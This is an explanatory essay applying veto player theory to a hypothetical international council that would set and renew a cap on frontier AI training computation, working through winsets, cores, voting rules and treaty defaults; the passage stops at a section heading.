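# Veto player theory and the stability of a pause on frontier AI scale-up

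## The question and the basic terms

Veto player theory is a political science theory about how hard it is to change a policy. It holds that how far a policy can move depends on which people and bodies must consent to the change and how far apart their preferences are. George Tsebelis developed it in the 1990s to compare national governments, but the same reasoning applies to any body whose members can refuse consent. One example would be a council of states, so far hypothetical, with authority over the size of the largest AI training runs.

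Suppose governments have agreed to pause the scale-up of frontier AI, so that no developer may train a system with more computation than the largest run to date has used. A company then asks to make a run ten times larger, which the council must approve before it can begin. Some member governments want the run to go ahead, while another would have preferred a stricter limit. The outcome depends on how many governments can block a decision, how far apart their positions are, and what the agreement prescribes if they reach no decision.

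Giving every member a veto could help protect a pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices that would enforce agreed rules inside AI chips, argues that if every approver can block, AI development goes ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders, and that this may be a fair demand for a technology with global consequences. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which floated digital "votes" and "vetoes" over risky training runs as a speculative measure for extreme scenarios, warns that every veto holder would gain enormous power over technical progress. A government that can stop the council from raising the limit can usually also stop it from lowering the limit or from renewing it before it expires.

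No such council exists as of December 2026. The closest thing to one is the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these have no means of enforcement or verification. The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a council in which the two countries would decide by consensus. Nobody appears to have published work applying veto player theory to such a body, so anything the theory implies for one is an inference.

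### Training computation and the training cap

During training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside an AI model until the model performs well on a large body of data. Adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training computation is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. A training cap limits that total for a single run. Here, a pause means a cap low enough to rule out any run larger than the largest so far.

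*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. This is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros).

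Because training computation grows exponentially, people write caps on it as powers of ten. At the historical rate, growth from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP takes about seventeen months, and so does growth from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹, although the second step adds ten times as many operations. The EU's AI Act already has a threshold in this form. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption places duties on the developer but forbids nothing, so the threshold is not a cap. The Act also directs the Commission to amend the figure, since the number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same analysis projects around 30 such models by the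 start of 2027. Under a pause, the number of developers constrained by a fixed cap would presumably grow in a similar way.

The theory works with distances between policies, so the scale used to measure a cap matters. If distance is measured in exponents, a government that prefers a cap of 10²⁸ operations is equally far from 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ and has no preference between them. If distance is measured in raw operations, the same government is ten times closer to 10²⁷ and much prefers the lower cap. Exponents seem to fit better because developers and regulators already think in multiples, but this is an assumption about how governments weigh risk. A cap on computation also does not limit other sources of progress. Epoch AI counts software efficiency among the causes of recent advances, so models could keep improving that way even if everyone respected the pause.

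### Where the theory came from

Comparative politics used to classify governments as presidential or parliamentary, two-party or multiparty, and having one legislative chamber or two. Scholars debated each distinction separately and could explain the same event in conflicting ways. Juan Linz attributed the breakdown of democracy in Chile to its presidential system, while Donald Horowitz blamed the plurality rule in its presidential elections. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, cites this dispute and proposes comparing all political systems by their capacity to change policy. He measures this capacity by identifying the veto players, which he defines as the individual or collective actors who must agree to a change of policy.

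The method is simple to apply, at least at first. Tsebelis (2000) notes in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that changing a law in Greece requires parliament to vote for a new one. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president all have to agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. Tsebelis (2002) sets out the full theory in *Veto Players*, which groups countries differently from the older classifications by regime type and party system. Italy and the United States differ in both, but each has many veto players, so the theory expects large policy changes to be hard in both countries. Greece and the United Kingdom each have one veto player, so policy there may change sharply.

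Many veto players with distant preferences are enough to keep a policy in place, but having few veto players does not guarantee change, because even a single decision maker can be satisfied with the status quo. The theory is therefore better at ruling out changes than at predicting them.

Tsebelis lists three causes of resistance to change: the number of veto players, the distance between them, and the internal cohesion of those that are groups. Cohesion matters little for a council if each state takes a single position, though this is a simplification because ministries and legislatures within a state often disagree. As in Tsebelis's analysis of governments, who can veto a decision in a proposed AI council matters more than whether the council is a United Nations agency, a treaty organisation or an informal club.

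### The terms, with a council of three

If a council of three states has a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in force and any change needs the agreement of all three, each state is a veto player. Under simple majority rule, no state would be a veto player, because the other two could outvote it. On Tsebelis's account, the council as a whole would instead be a single collective veto player. Tsebelis sees a change of this kind in the Single European Act of 1987, which introduced majority voting in a European council where each government had previously held a veto in practice, and hundreds of pieces of legislation followed.

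Influence differs from a veto, though the line between them can blur. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) recounts how 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and how Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Google did not formally need the employees' consent, but if it could not have replaced those who might leave, their consent was necessary in practice. The same could be true of a state that makes the chips but has no seat on the council.

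A member's ideal point is the policy it likes best, here its preferred cap. Suppose A would choose 10²⁸, B 10²⁹ and C 10³⁰. In the basic model, a member prefers whichever of two proposals is closer to its ideal point, on either side. Tsebelis concedes that real legislators care whether a budget comes out above or below their figure, but he keeps the simpler version because the logic still holds. The asymmetry could be severe with AI, because a government that fears a catastrophe may mind a cap ten times too high far more than one ten times too low.

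The status quo is the policy in force when the members vote, which is a cap of 10²⁷ in the example. The reversion point is the policy that applies if they reach no decision. The two are often the same. If B proposes 10²⁹ and A refuses, the cap stays at 10²⁷. But suppose the cap lapses on 31 December unless all three members renew it. On 30 December the status quo is still 10²⁷, but the reversion point is no cap, so any one member can remove the limit on training by refusing to renew. The reversion point can also be stricter than the status quo. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which a chip falls back on a more restrictive baseline when its current rules expire.

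Tsebelis knew about this gap, and in his 1995 article he calls "default solution" the more accurate term. In the book he explains that he keeps "status quo" because the two are the same most of the time. His evidence includes Herbert Doering's study of eighteen Western European countries, where the final parliamentary vote was between the bill and the status quo for 73 per cent of 541 bills. Those were bills in national parliaments, and his shorthand would mislead if applied to a treaty with an expiry date.

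The agenda setter is the member or official who decides which proposal the others vote on. Suppose the reversion point is again 10²⁷. A, whose ideal point is 10²⁸, will accept anything between 10²⁷ and 10²⁹, and so will the other two. If A drafts the only proposal, the council gets 10²⁸. If C drafts the only proposal, C will ask for just under 10²⁹, and A will still vote yes. The cap is therefore almost ten times higher when C sets the agenda than when A does, even though the governments and the voting rule are the same.

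Policy stability is Tsebelis's name for the difficulty of moving policy far from the status quo. Suppose A holds an election and its new government is happy with 10²⁷. It now refuses every increase, B and C refuse every cut, and stability is complete. Who drafts the proposals no longer matters, since none can pass. (Theorists describe this by saying that the winset, the set of policies able to defeat the reversion point, is empty, and that the status quo lies in the unanimity core, where any change leaves some veto player worse off.)

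"Stability" is a neutral term here. Whether people want the status quo to be hard to change depends on whether they like it, a point that Tsebelis calls a tautology and is surprised to find so often ignored. This is awkward for advocates of a pause. Until a cap exists, the status quo is to have no cap, and governments whose consent is necessary can protect that status quo just as well as they could later protect a pause.

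### Stall, small steps and collapse

Once a pause is in force, a council with vetoes could leave it in one of several conditions, and the phrase "the pause is stable" tends to obscure the differences between them.

In an indefinite stall, the cap stays where it is because some veto player rejects every alternative, as in the case of A after its election. The stall also blocks corrections, even though it looks like success to a supporter of the pause. If new evidence suggested that runs of 10²⁶ FLOP were already dangerous, B and C could refuse to lower the cap, and it would stay at 10²⁷.

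If all the veto players want some increase but the most cautious of them wants very little, the cap will probably rise in small steps. If A's ideal point were 1.4×10²⁷, A would reject any proposal to more than double the cap. Tsebelis explains that when few alternatives can defeat the status quo, any change will be incremental. He adds that if changing policy is itself costly, the players may not bother with a slight improvement, and the cap would then stay where it is. This is a real possibility for a council, because international negotiation is slow and expensive. Strictly speaking, even a small first step ends the pause, because it permits a run larger than any before. Scale-up would still be slower, and the difference could be considerable. A cap that doubled every year would rise eightfold in three years, compared with 125-fold at the growth rate since 2020.

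In a collapse, the cap stops binding even though the council never agreed to raise it. The agreement may expire without the majority or consensus needed to renew it, or a member that has lost every vote may leave. Tsebelis treats policy stability within states as a cause of government and regime instability. A parliamentary government that cannot change policy may resign, and a presidential system that cannot resolve its problems may give way to a military regime. Extending this to a council of states is an inference, but if anything the danger seems greater there, since a government can usually withdraw from a treaty more easily than a party can overthrow a constitution. If a veto holds the cap at 10²⁷ for ten years against C's wishes, C has a reason to leave throughout that period.

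Policy stability describes how hard a rule is to change, and a rule that is hard to change may still be disobeyed. C could vote to keep the cap at 10²⁷ while a laboratory on its territory secretly trained a model with 10²⁸, which would end the pause without changing the policy. Conversely, every developer might respect a cap that a bare majority could lift at any time. Compliance depends largely on whether anyone can detect a breach. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate training computation, from the developer's hardware or from the model's parameters, and finds limitations in both. It also discusses the challenge of verifying training runs, including those that developers never declare. Inspectors would have to discover an undeclared run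 before they could estimate its computation.

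## Theory: how the number and spread of veto holders limit change

Another hypothetical council has three member states, again with a veto each. Its caps are given as exponents, so 24 means 10²⁴ FLOP. The current cap is 24, and it stays in place if the members fail to agree. The members' preferred caps are 25, 26 and 28. These numbers are invented, and a pause would not need a cap nearly as strict as 24, since the largest known run used about 500 times as much computation.

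These positions determine which caps could replace the present one (the winset) and which caps no vote could change once in force (the unanimity core).

### Working out the winset and the core

Members prefer whichever cap is closer to their ideal point. The member at 25 is one step from the current cap of 24, so it accepts anything between 24 and 26. Each member's limit is as far from its ideal point as the current cap is, but on the other side. If the ideal point is *a* and the current cap is *s*, the limit is 2*a* − *s*, which is 28 for the member at 26 and 32 for the member at 28. *Veto Games* (Miller 2000), a paper on the American president's veto, uses the same construction.

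A proposal needs all three votes, so it has to lie in all three ranges. The ranges are 24 to 26, 24 to 28 and 24 to 32, and the part they share is 24 to 26. This is the winset. The most cautious member alone fixes its upper end. (At exactly 26 that member would be indifferent, so a proposer would have to ask for very slightly less, but the difference is negligible.)

A cap is in the core if at least one member would refuse to raise it and at least one would refuse to lower it. At 24.5 all three members want a higher cap, so 24.5 is outside the core. At 25 the most cautious member has its ideal cap and refuses any change. At 27 the members at 25 and 26 refuse an increase, and the member at 28 refuses a cut. Above 28 all three would agree to a cut. The core therefore runs from the lowest ideal point, 25, to the highest, 28.

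The core depends on fewer assumptions than the winset does. If the member at 25 measured distance in raw operations instead of exponents, it would like a cap of 1.9×10²⁵ as much as one of 10²⁴, and it would refuse anything above about 25.3. If, still using exponents, it minded an excess twice as much as a shortfall, its limit would be 25.5. The winset shrinks in both cases, but the core still runs from 25 to 28. The core requires only that each member has a favourite cap and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction.

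### One move, then a stall

As in the earlier council, the outcome depends on who proposes the cap. The boldest member would propose 26, the highest cap the most cautious member will accept. The most cautious member would propose 25, its own ideal point. The member whose ideal point is 26 would also propose 26, since the others would accept it.

Either way, the cap then stays where it is. If it is at 26, the member that prefers 25 wants to lower it and the member that prefers 28 wants to raise it, and each can block the other. If it is at 25, the most cautious member blocks any change.

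The result does not depend on these particular numbers. When the current cap is below every member's ideal point, a member with the right to propose asks for its own ideal point or, if that would be vetoed, the highest cap the most cautious member will accept. Either proposal falls within the range of members' ideal points, so the first successful proposal is always in the core. With fixed preferences and a unanimity rule, the theory therefore predicts that the cap will move once and then stay put. For it to keep rising, something has to change between votes, such as what the members want or what happens if they fail to agree.

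The single move may be large. In this example, the boldest member's proposal raises the cap a hundredfold, but even a cap of 26 is below the largest known run, so the pause would survive. If the council had started with a cap of 26.5, that cap would already have been inside the core, and no proposal could have passed.

### Adding members

Suppose a fourth state with a veto joins, and its ideal point is 27. It will accept anything from 24 to 30. The range acceptable to all is still 24 to 26, and the core still runs from 25 to 28, so the new veto changes neither. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose position lies among those of the existing veto players has no effect on what can pass.

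The proof is short when there is only one issue. If a proposal would raise the cap from 24 to 25.8, the halfway point is 24.9, so every member whose ideal point is above 24.9 votes yes and every member below it votes no. The members at 25 and 28 are both above the halfway point, so anyone between them is too and also votes yes. Tsebelis proves the case with several issues in the same way, using a line or a plane instead of the halfway point.

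His example is France, where the constitution lets the president refuse government decrees. This power makes a practical difference only when the president's position lies outside the parliamentary majority's. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and the majority had to introduce the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

If the fourth state's ideal point is 24.3 instead, it will accept nothing above 24.6. The winset shrinks to the range from 24 to 24.6, and the core widens to the range from 24.3 to 28. The cap can now rise at most fourfold, down from a hundredfold. The choice of proposer also matters less, because the most cautious member would propose 24.3 and the boldest 24.6. Those proposals differ by a factor of two, down from ten.

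Adding a fourth state with an ideal point of 30 has a different effect. The winset remains 24 to 26, because the member at 25 already blocks larger increases, but the core now extends to 30. If the cap stood at 29, for example, the original three would all vote to lower it, and the newcomer could stop them. A government that wants faster scale-up can therefore keep a loose cap from being tightened, though its veto does not make a strict cap any harder to raise.

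The number of veto holders therefore matters only through their spread. A council of thirty states with ideal points between 25 and 28, including one at each end, is exactly as hard to move as the council of three. For this reason, Tsebelis warns that simply counting veto players can mislead. He also shows that adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because a proposal that satisfies four members must also satisfy any three of them. In practice, number and spread are probably related, since each additional state could be an outlier. But for someone designing a council, whether one particular state gets a veto may well matter more than the number of members.

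### When fewer than all the votes are enough

Many international bodies decide by a supermajority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. No single member then has a veto, but a large enough group can block a proposal. With *n* members and *q* votes needed, the smallest such group has *n* − *q* + 1 members.

If the members' ideal points are ranked from lowest to highest, the core runs from the (*n* − *q* + 1)th point to the *q*th. Below this range, at least *q* members want a higher cap, so a small increase passes, and above it at least *q* want a lower cap, so a small cut passes. Within the range, neither can pass. In a 2025 chapter, *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis works this out for seven legislators at points 1 to 7. If a constitutional amendment needs five votes, the core runs from 3 to 5, and if it needs six, from 2 to 6. Miller gives the same formula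 for the members of Congress who decide whether it can override a presidential veto. He observes that the size of the required majority and the spread of preferences independently affect the gap between the two pivotal members.

In a hypothetical council of nine, the members' ideal points are 24.3, 25, 25.5, 26, 26.5, 27, 27.5, 28 and 28.5, and the cap is again at 24.

| Votes needed | Members needed to block | Ideal point of the member who limits an increase | Caps that could replace 24 | Core |
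|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 24.3 | 24 to 24.6 | 24.3 to 28.5 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 25.5 | 24 to 27 | 25.5 to 27.5 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 26.5 | 24 to 29 | 26.5 only |

Moving from unanimity to seven votes raises the highest attainable cap from four times the present cap to a thousand times. The two most cautious members can no longer stop an increase, so the council has to satisfy only the member at 25.5. The change also makes cuts easier, because seven votes could lower a cap of 28 that would be permanent under unanimity.

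Under simple majority rule, a majority can change any cap except 26.5, the middle member's ideal point. If the boldest member proposes first, it can get its ideal point of 28.5, because five members prefer that to 24. If the member at 25 proposes next, it can lower the cap to 25, again with five votes. The boldest member can then raise it to just under 28. If these two kept taking turns to propose and each looked no further than the next vote, the cap would keep swinging by a factor of almost a thousand. Members who thought ahead would vote differently, but majority rule would still differ greatly from unanimity.

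Counting possible coalitions is another way to compare voting rules. Nine members can split into yes and no camps in 512 ways. A proposal passes in one of these splits under unanimity (0.2 per cent), in 46 when seven votes are enough (9 per cent), and in 256 under simple majority (50 per cent). *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS* (Tsebelis 2005) made this count for the European Union's Council of Ministers after its enlargement to 25 states. Under the Nice Treaty, 3.6 per cent of coalitions could pass a decision, compared with 22.5 per cent under a simpler rule proposed in 2003 and 10.1 per cent under the compromise that followed.

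Tsebelis admits that such counts ignore preferences. Winning coalitions may be a tiny share of all possible coalitions and still form constantly if the governments want nearly the same things. If all nine members of the AI council came to prefer a cap of 26, they would agree to it at once, even though the percentages would not change. The count measures how demanding a rule is, while the core also depends on the members' preferences.

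The European case also shows that members may defend a voting rule as firmly as a policy. Spain and Poland had more votes under the Nice rules than their populations would suggest, and they vetoed the simpler rule at the summit in Rome. A council that began with unanimity would probably have the same difficulty changing its voting rule. The member at 24.3 would lose its veto over changes to the cap if seven votes became enough, and under unanimity it could block the switch.

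Absences can make a rule stricter than it appears. Some bodies require a majority of all members rather than of those who vote, and Tsebelis calculates that when a third of the members are away, such a rule requires the votes of three-quarters of those present. Suppose the nine-member council needs seven votes and the member that wants the largest increase, at 28.5, walks out in protest. Seven of the remaining eight must now agree, so a proposal has to satisfy the member at 25, and the walkout lowers the highest attainable cap from 27 to 26.

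According to the 2025 chapter, adding a requirement never shrinks the core, and adding an alternative route to a decision never enlarges it. Suppose the council could act either by unanimity or by seven votes together with the approval of a scientific panel that favours a cap of 25. Under unanimity alone, the core is 24.3 to 28.5. Under the second procedure alone, it is 25 to 27.5, because the panel blocks some increases that seven members would support. A cap is secure only if neither route can change it, so the combined core is 25 to 27.5. An alternative route added for emergencies could therefore also be used to raise the cap, unless the treaty limited it to cuts.

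### Linking the cap to other issues

So far the members have voted on the cap alone. Governments often negotiate over several issues together, and a package can pass even when none of its parts could pass separately.

The council of three, stalled at a cap of 26, now also considers how intrusive inspections of data centres should be, from 0 (none) to 3. Each government is assumed to care as much about one step of inspection as about a tenfold change in the cap. On a graph with the cap on the horizontal axis and inspections on the vertical, each member therefore prefers whichever package is closer in a straight line to the one it wants most. The member at 25 wants inspections at level 3, the member at 26 wants level 2, and the member at 28 wants none. There are currently no inspections.

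Neither issue can change on its own, because the most cautious member blocks a higher cap and the boldest blocks inspections. But all three members would vote for a package that sets the cap at 27 and inspections at level 1, because it brings policy closer to each member's ideal point. The most cautious member's distance falls from 3.2 steps to 2.8, and the distance for each of the other two falls from 2 to 1.4.

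This package raised the cap, which an advocate of a pause may not welcome, but linking issues can also lower it. Suppose the cap is stuck at 27 and the second issue is sharing the benefits of AI, such as revenue or access to models, measured on a similar scale. There is no sharing at present. The member at 25 wants none, the member at 26 wants one step, and the member at 28 wants three. A package that cuts the cap to 26 and introduces one step of sharing brings all three closer to what they want. The member at 28 accepts a cap ten times lower in return for a share of what existing systems produce.

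Both deals depend on how the governments' preferences line up. If the boldest member did not care about sharing, the others would have nothing to offer it. Linkage also does not end stalls. With three veto holders and two issues, the unanimity core is the triangle whose corners are their ideal points, or the line between the outer two if all three points lie on a line, as in these examples. Both packages fall inside the core, so neither can be changed once the council adopts it. Tsebelis draws a case in which the status quo lies inside such a triangle and cannot change, even when one of the three players shifts position considerably.

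Under simple majority rule, linkage has a more drastic effect, because with two issues the core usually disappears. The 2025 chapter shows this with seven legislators whose positions are scattered across a plane. A line can be drawn through two of them so that at least four are on the line or to one side of it, and at least four are on the line or to the other side. For any policy off the line, the legislators on the line or on its far side form a majority that prefers the nearest point on the line. There are many such lines and no point lies on all of them, so some majority can always find an improvement. When five or six of the seven votes are necessary, a core survives. A council that decided by five votes of nine and had settled at 26.5 could expect even that point to become unstable once it began to trade the cap against inspections or benefits.

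### Members that are themselves divided

A seat on the council might belong to a body with internal disagreements, such as the European Union, or to a state whose legislature has to approve any change. Tsebelis calls the similarity of positions within a veto player its cohesion. He claims that when veto players decide internally by majority, less cohesion makes policy easier to change.

A divided body may accept larger changes than a single person would, because it can form different majorities for different packages. On a plane with two issues, draw every line that has at least half of the body's members on or to each side of it. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all these lines. If its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo and its radius is *r*, the body may accept packages up to *d* + 2*r* from the centre, while one person at the centre would accept nothing further away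 than *d*. If *d* is 2 and *r* is 0.2, the limit rises from 2 to 2.4. The more divided the body, the larger the yolk tends to be. Tsebelis applies this to the United States, where a status quo that would be immovable if the House and Senate were single people can still change a little. He suggests that this is why President Clinton's health plan failed while small reforms later passed.

If an AI council decides only on the cap, the yolk shrinks to a point. A union of five states at 25, 26, 27, 28 and 29 that decides by majority then behaves exactly like a single state at 27, and so does a union at 23, 25, 27, 29 and 31. Division within such a union makes a difference only when the council links the cap to other issues.

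The effect also reverses if the member needs an internal supermajority. If each union needs the support of four of its five states to vote yes on the council, and the current cap is 24, the first union can accept a cap of up to 28, the limit for its state at 26. The more divided union can accept only up to 26, the limit for its state at 25. If both decided by majority, each could accept up to 30. Tsebelis points out that the United States Senate is in effect a supermajority body, because ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of its members. Internal division can therefore help or hinder change, depending on the divided government's own decision rule, and a treaty on AI would probably leave that rule to each member.

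### Where the assumptions are weakest

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The boldest member could secure a cap of 26 only because it knew exactly how much the member at 25 would tolerate. If it had guessed that member's ideal point was 25.5, it would have asked for 27, been refused and ended up with 24, although all three would have preferred 25 or 25.5. Miller describes the same failure in a Congress that passes the bill it likes best without anticipating the president's veto. A stall can therefore occur outside the core because the proposer misjudged the others.

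The members also have a reason to mislead each other. If the member at 25 could convince the boldest member that its ideal point was 24.5, the boldest would expect it to refuse anything above 25 and would propose 25, which is what the member at 25 wants. Governments' public statements about acceptable caps would be part of the bargaining, so they may be poor evidence of what those governments would actually accept.

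The theory also assumes that members use their vetoes. According to Ganghof (2003), all veto player approaches share the idea that an actor with veto power will use it to further her interests. Tsebelis allows for exceptions. A party in a coalition government may accept a policy it dislikes to avoid a crisis, and on that issue it is not a veto player. A small state that depended on another council member for chips or military protection might do the same, and there would then be fewer effective vetoes than the treaty granted.

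Tsebelis deliberately leaves out side payments, including promises of future support on other issues. He accepts that they occur, but argues that they make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. For a council of states this is a serious omission. The member at 28 might offer the member at 25 a trade agreement or a security guarantee in return for a cap of 27, and nobody could have predicted that result from a diagram of caps and inspections. Linkage is easier to analyse because both issues are part of the same agreement and each government's position on them is at least in principle observable. With side payments, a stall shows only that nobody has yet been willing to offer what the blocking member would accept.

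The model also leaves out power used outside the vote. When veto players cannot agree, courts and officials gain room to act, because overruling them would take the same agreement that is missing. One of Tsebelis's examples is the European Court of Justice, which pushed integration forward while countries held national vetoes and played a smaller role once majority voting replaced them. An AI council would need officials to decide what counts as one training run and how to estimate its computation. Suppose the three-member council is stalled at 26 and the officials adopt a counting method that in effect allows runs of 10²⁷·⁵ FLOP. The member at 28 prefers this and would refuse to reverse it. The wide core makes the cap hard for members to change, but it also means that officials could move the effective cap anywhere between 25 and 28 without any risk that a unanimous vote would overturn their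 decision.

Finally, the 2025 chapter notes that the core is a concept from cooperative game theory, which assumes that agreements are enforceable. Similarly, Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, studied only democracies because elsewhere a constitution may have little to do with what actually happens. It is doubtful that agreements in a council of sovereign states would be enforceable. Under the deal that combined a cap of 27 with inspections, the boldest member could begin larger runs at once, while the most cautious would have to wait to see whether the inspectors were let in. If the cautious member doubted that they would be, it might reject a package that it preferred on paper, and the cap would stay at 26.

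## Theory: what happens when no decision is reached

Whenever the council of three failed to agree, its cap stayed at 24. A treaty could instead let the cap lapse, raise it on a schedule or refer it to an outside body. The default affects what the members will accept, even if their preferences and vetoes stay the same.

### The take-it-or-leave-it model

The standard account of this effect comes from local spending votes in the United States. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that will pass and is the only person allowed to propose one. Residents accept or reject the proposal in a referendum. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback amount set by law, which the official cannot influence.

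Suppose the superintendent needs the support of a voter who wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $8 million, this voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is zero and the schools would close, the same voter will accept up to $20 million. The superintendent can therefore get a larger budget when the fallback is worse for the voter.

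The earlier formula for a member's limit still works if the reversion point replaces the current cap. A member with ideal point *v* and reversion point *r* accepts any policy between *r* and 2*v* − *r*. The agenda setter then picks the acceptable policy nearest its own ideal point. In a referendum, a policy is acceptable if half the voters support it. In a council with vetoes, every member must support it.

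Romer and Rosenthal derive their result without the formula, using the same weak assumption about preferences that the core needs. If the fallback budget is below the one the median voter prefers, lowering the fallback can never reduce the budget that passes and may raise it. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and voters approve more money the worse the old bridge is. If the bridge is bad enough, they approve more than any of them would like to spend.

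The model covers a single vote in which the official knows everyone's preferences and the voters do not bargain with each other. A second paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979), addresses uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections.

### The same council with other defaults

The council members' ideal points are again 25, 26 and 28. All three must agree, one of them makes the only proposal, and nothing varies except the default.

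| Default | Caps that all three accept | Result if the member at 25 proposes | Result if the member at 26 proposes | Result if the member at 28 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 to 26 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| 26 | 26 only | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 29 | 27 to 29 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| 31 | 25 to 31 | 25 | 26 | 28 |

A default of 24 is the earlier case, where the pause persists. A default of 29 means the cap lapses and developers go on to runs of 10²⁹ FLOP. A jump that large is conceivable after a long pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on whether two rival countries could sustain a pause, assumes that installed computing capacity doubles every six months whether or not developers may use it for larger runs. At that rate, a developer that could manage a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the pause began could manage one of 10²⁹ five years later.

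With a default of 29, the cap ends at 27 or 28. Whether the most cautious or the boldest member makes the proposal, the cap is a hundred times higher than it would be if the default were to continue the pause.

The default also determines whose veto matters. If the pause persists by default, the most cautious member's veto matters. If the cap lapses, that member gains nothing by refusing, because 29 is the outcome it likes least. The boldest member's veto matters instead, because it is only one step from 29 and can refuse anything below 27. Romer and Rosenthal find the same kind of shift in their bridge example, where the condition of the old bridge determines which of three voters' support decides the outcome.

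A default of 26, like any other from 25 to 28, stays in place because that range is the unanimity core. An expiry clause is therefore most likely to end the agreement if developers would go only moderately further without the agreement. If a shortage of chips would stop them at 27, the member at 28 would refuse every lower cap and let the agreement lapse. If they would go to 29, all three members prefer some cap to none and should be able to renew the agreement, provided they judge each other's limits correctly.

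A default of 31 is too high even for the boldest member, which would now accept a cap as low as 25. All three members will accept any of the three ideal points, so whichever member drafts the renewal gets its own ideal point. An expiry date can therefore help a cautious government, but only if that government drafts the renewal and the others also fear a lapse.

A lapse might also end inspections. Romer and Rosenthal prove that making the default worse for everyone never reduces the agenda setter's room to choose, whatever level of spending comes with that default. If the default is 29 and each member dislikes losing inspections as much as one more step on the scale, the boldest member would accept a cap of 26, and the most cautious member could propose it.

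### Choosing a default

Under international law, a treaty that does not mention an end generally stays in force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which all the parties together can end such a treaty at any time. One party can leave only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, with a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks states would probably invoke this exception if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking them.

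A right to withdraw weakens persistence considerably. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If the boldest member gives notice and the others would abandon the cap once it left, the default for the next vote becomes wherever developers would go without a cap, instead of 24. The most cautious member can then no longer preserve the cap by vetoing a change, so members bargain as if the treaty had an expiry date even if it has none.

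An expiry date has the advantage that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. Finke also sees drawbacks, because developers who expect the agreement to end can spend its last years preparing for larger runs, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal can time their efforts to the date. The United States and Russia extended New START, their nuclear arms treaty, by five years when it was a month from expiry. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

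In 1976 the US Congress considered a bill to make federal programmes seek fresh authority every five years. Its supporters wanted to eliminate waste, but Romer and Rosenthal saw another danger. If Congress was unwilling to lose a programme, the threat of a zero budget might help the agency that ran it to ask for more. They concluded that a fallback above zero would control such spending better. An AI agreement that all its members are afraid to lose would give similar leverage to whoever writes the renewal.

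A single scheduled increase in the cap can work against the boldest member, even though it looks like a concession. Suppose the treaty raises the cap from 24 to 25 unless the council decides otherwise, and 25 is the most cautious member's ideal. That member then refuses to go further, so the cap stays at 25. If the pause had persisted at 24, the boldest member could have obtained 26.

Oregon's school districts had a default of this kind. Without a referendum, they could raise up to an amount that depended on their spending in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a large 1916 base would spend less than similar districts with a small one, because their officials had less to threaten voters with. In 1978 Romer and Rosenthal were still developing a test of this prediction.

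The protection disappears if the default keeps rising on schedule. Suppose it rises tenfold, or one point, every year. In the second year it reaches 26, and the most cautious member wants to stop the rise but cannot, because the other two prefer 26 or more. The default then rises to 27 and 28 because the boldest member vetoes any cut. If the members consider each vote separately, they do not all agree to intervene until the default reaches 29.

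If a third body decides when the council cannot, the default is whatever the members expect that body to choose. A scientific panel that favours 25 would keep the cap at 25, but one that favours 23 might produce a looser cap, because the most cautious member would accept anything up to 27 to avoid 23, and the boldest would propose 27. If the cautious member minds an excess twice as much as a shortfall, it would accept only up to 26, which is still more than the 25.5 it would accept if the pause persisted at 24.

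An unpredictable panel could encourage agreement. Suppose the members think the panel is equally likely to choose 24 or 28. Each then expects to end up an average of two steps from its ideal point, and all three would do better to settle on 26.5. Governments might still refuse to join on such terms. Finke proposes that a new organisation spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would have to approve those conditions, because the organisation might otherwise make them too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. The organisation would therefore set the agenda, and the agreement appears to expire by default.

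### Why a frozen cap does not freeze capability

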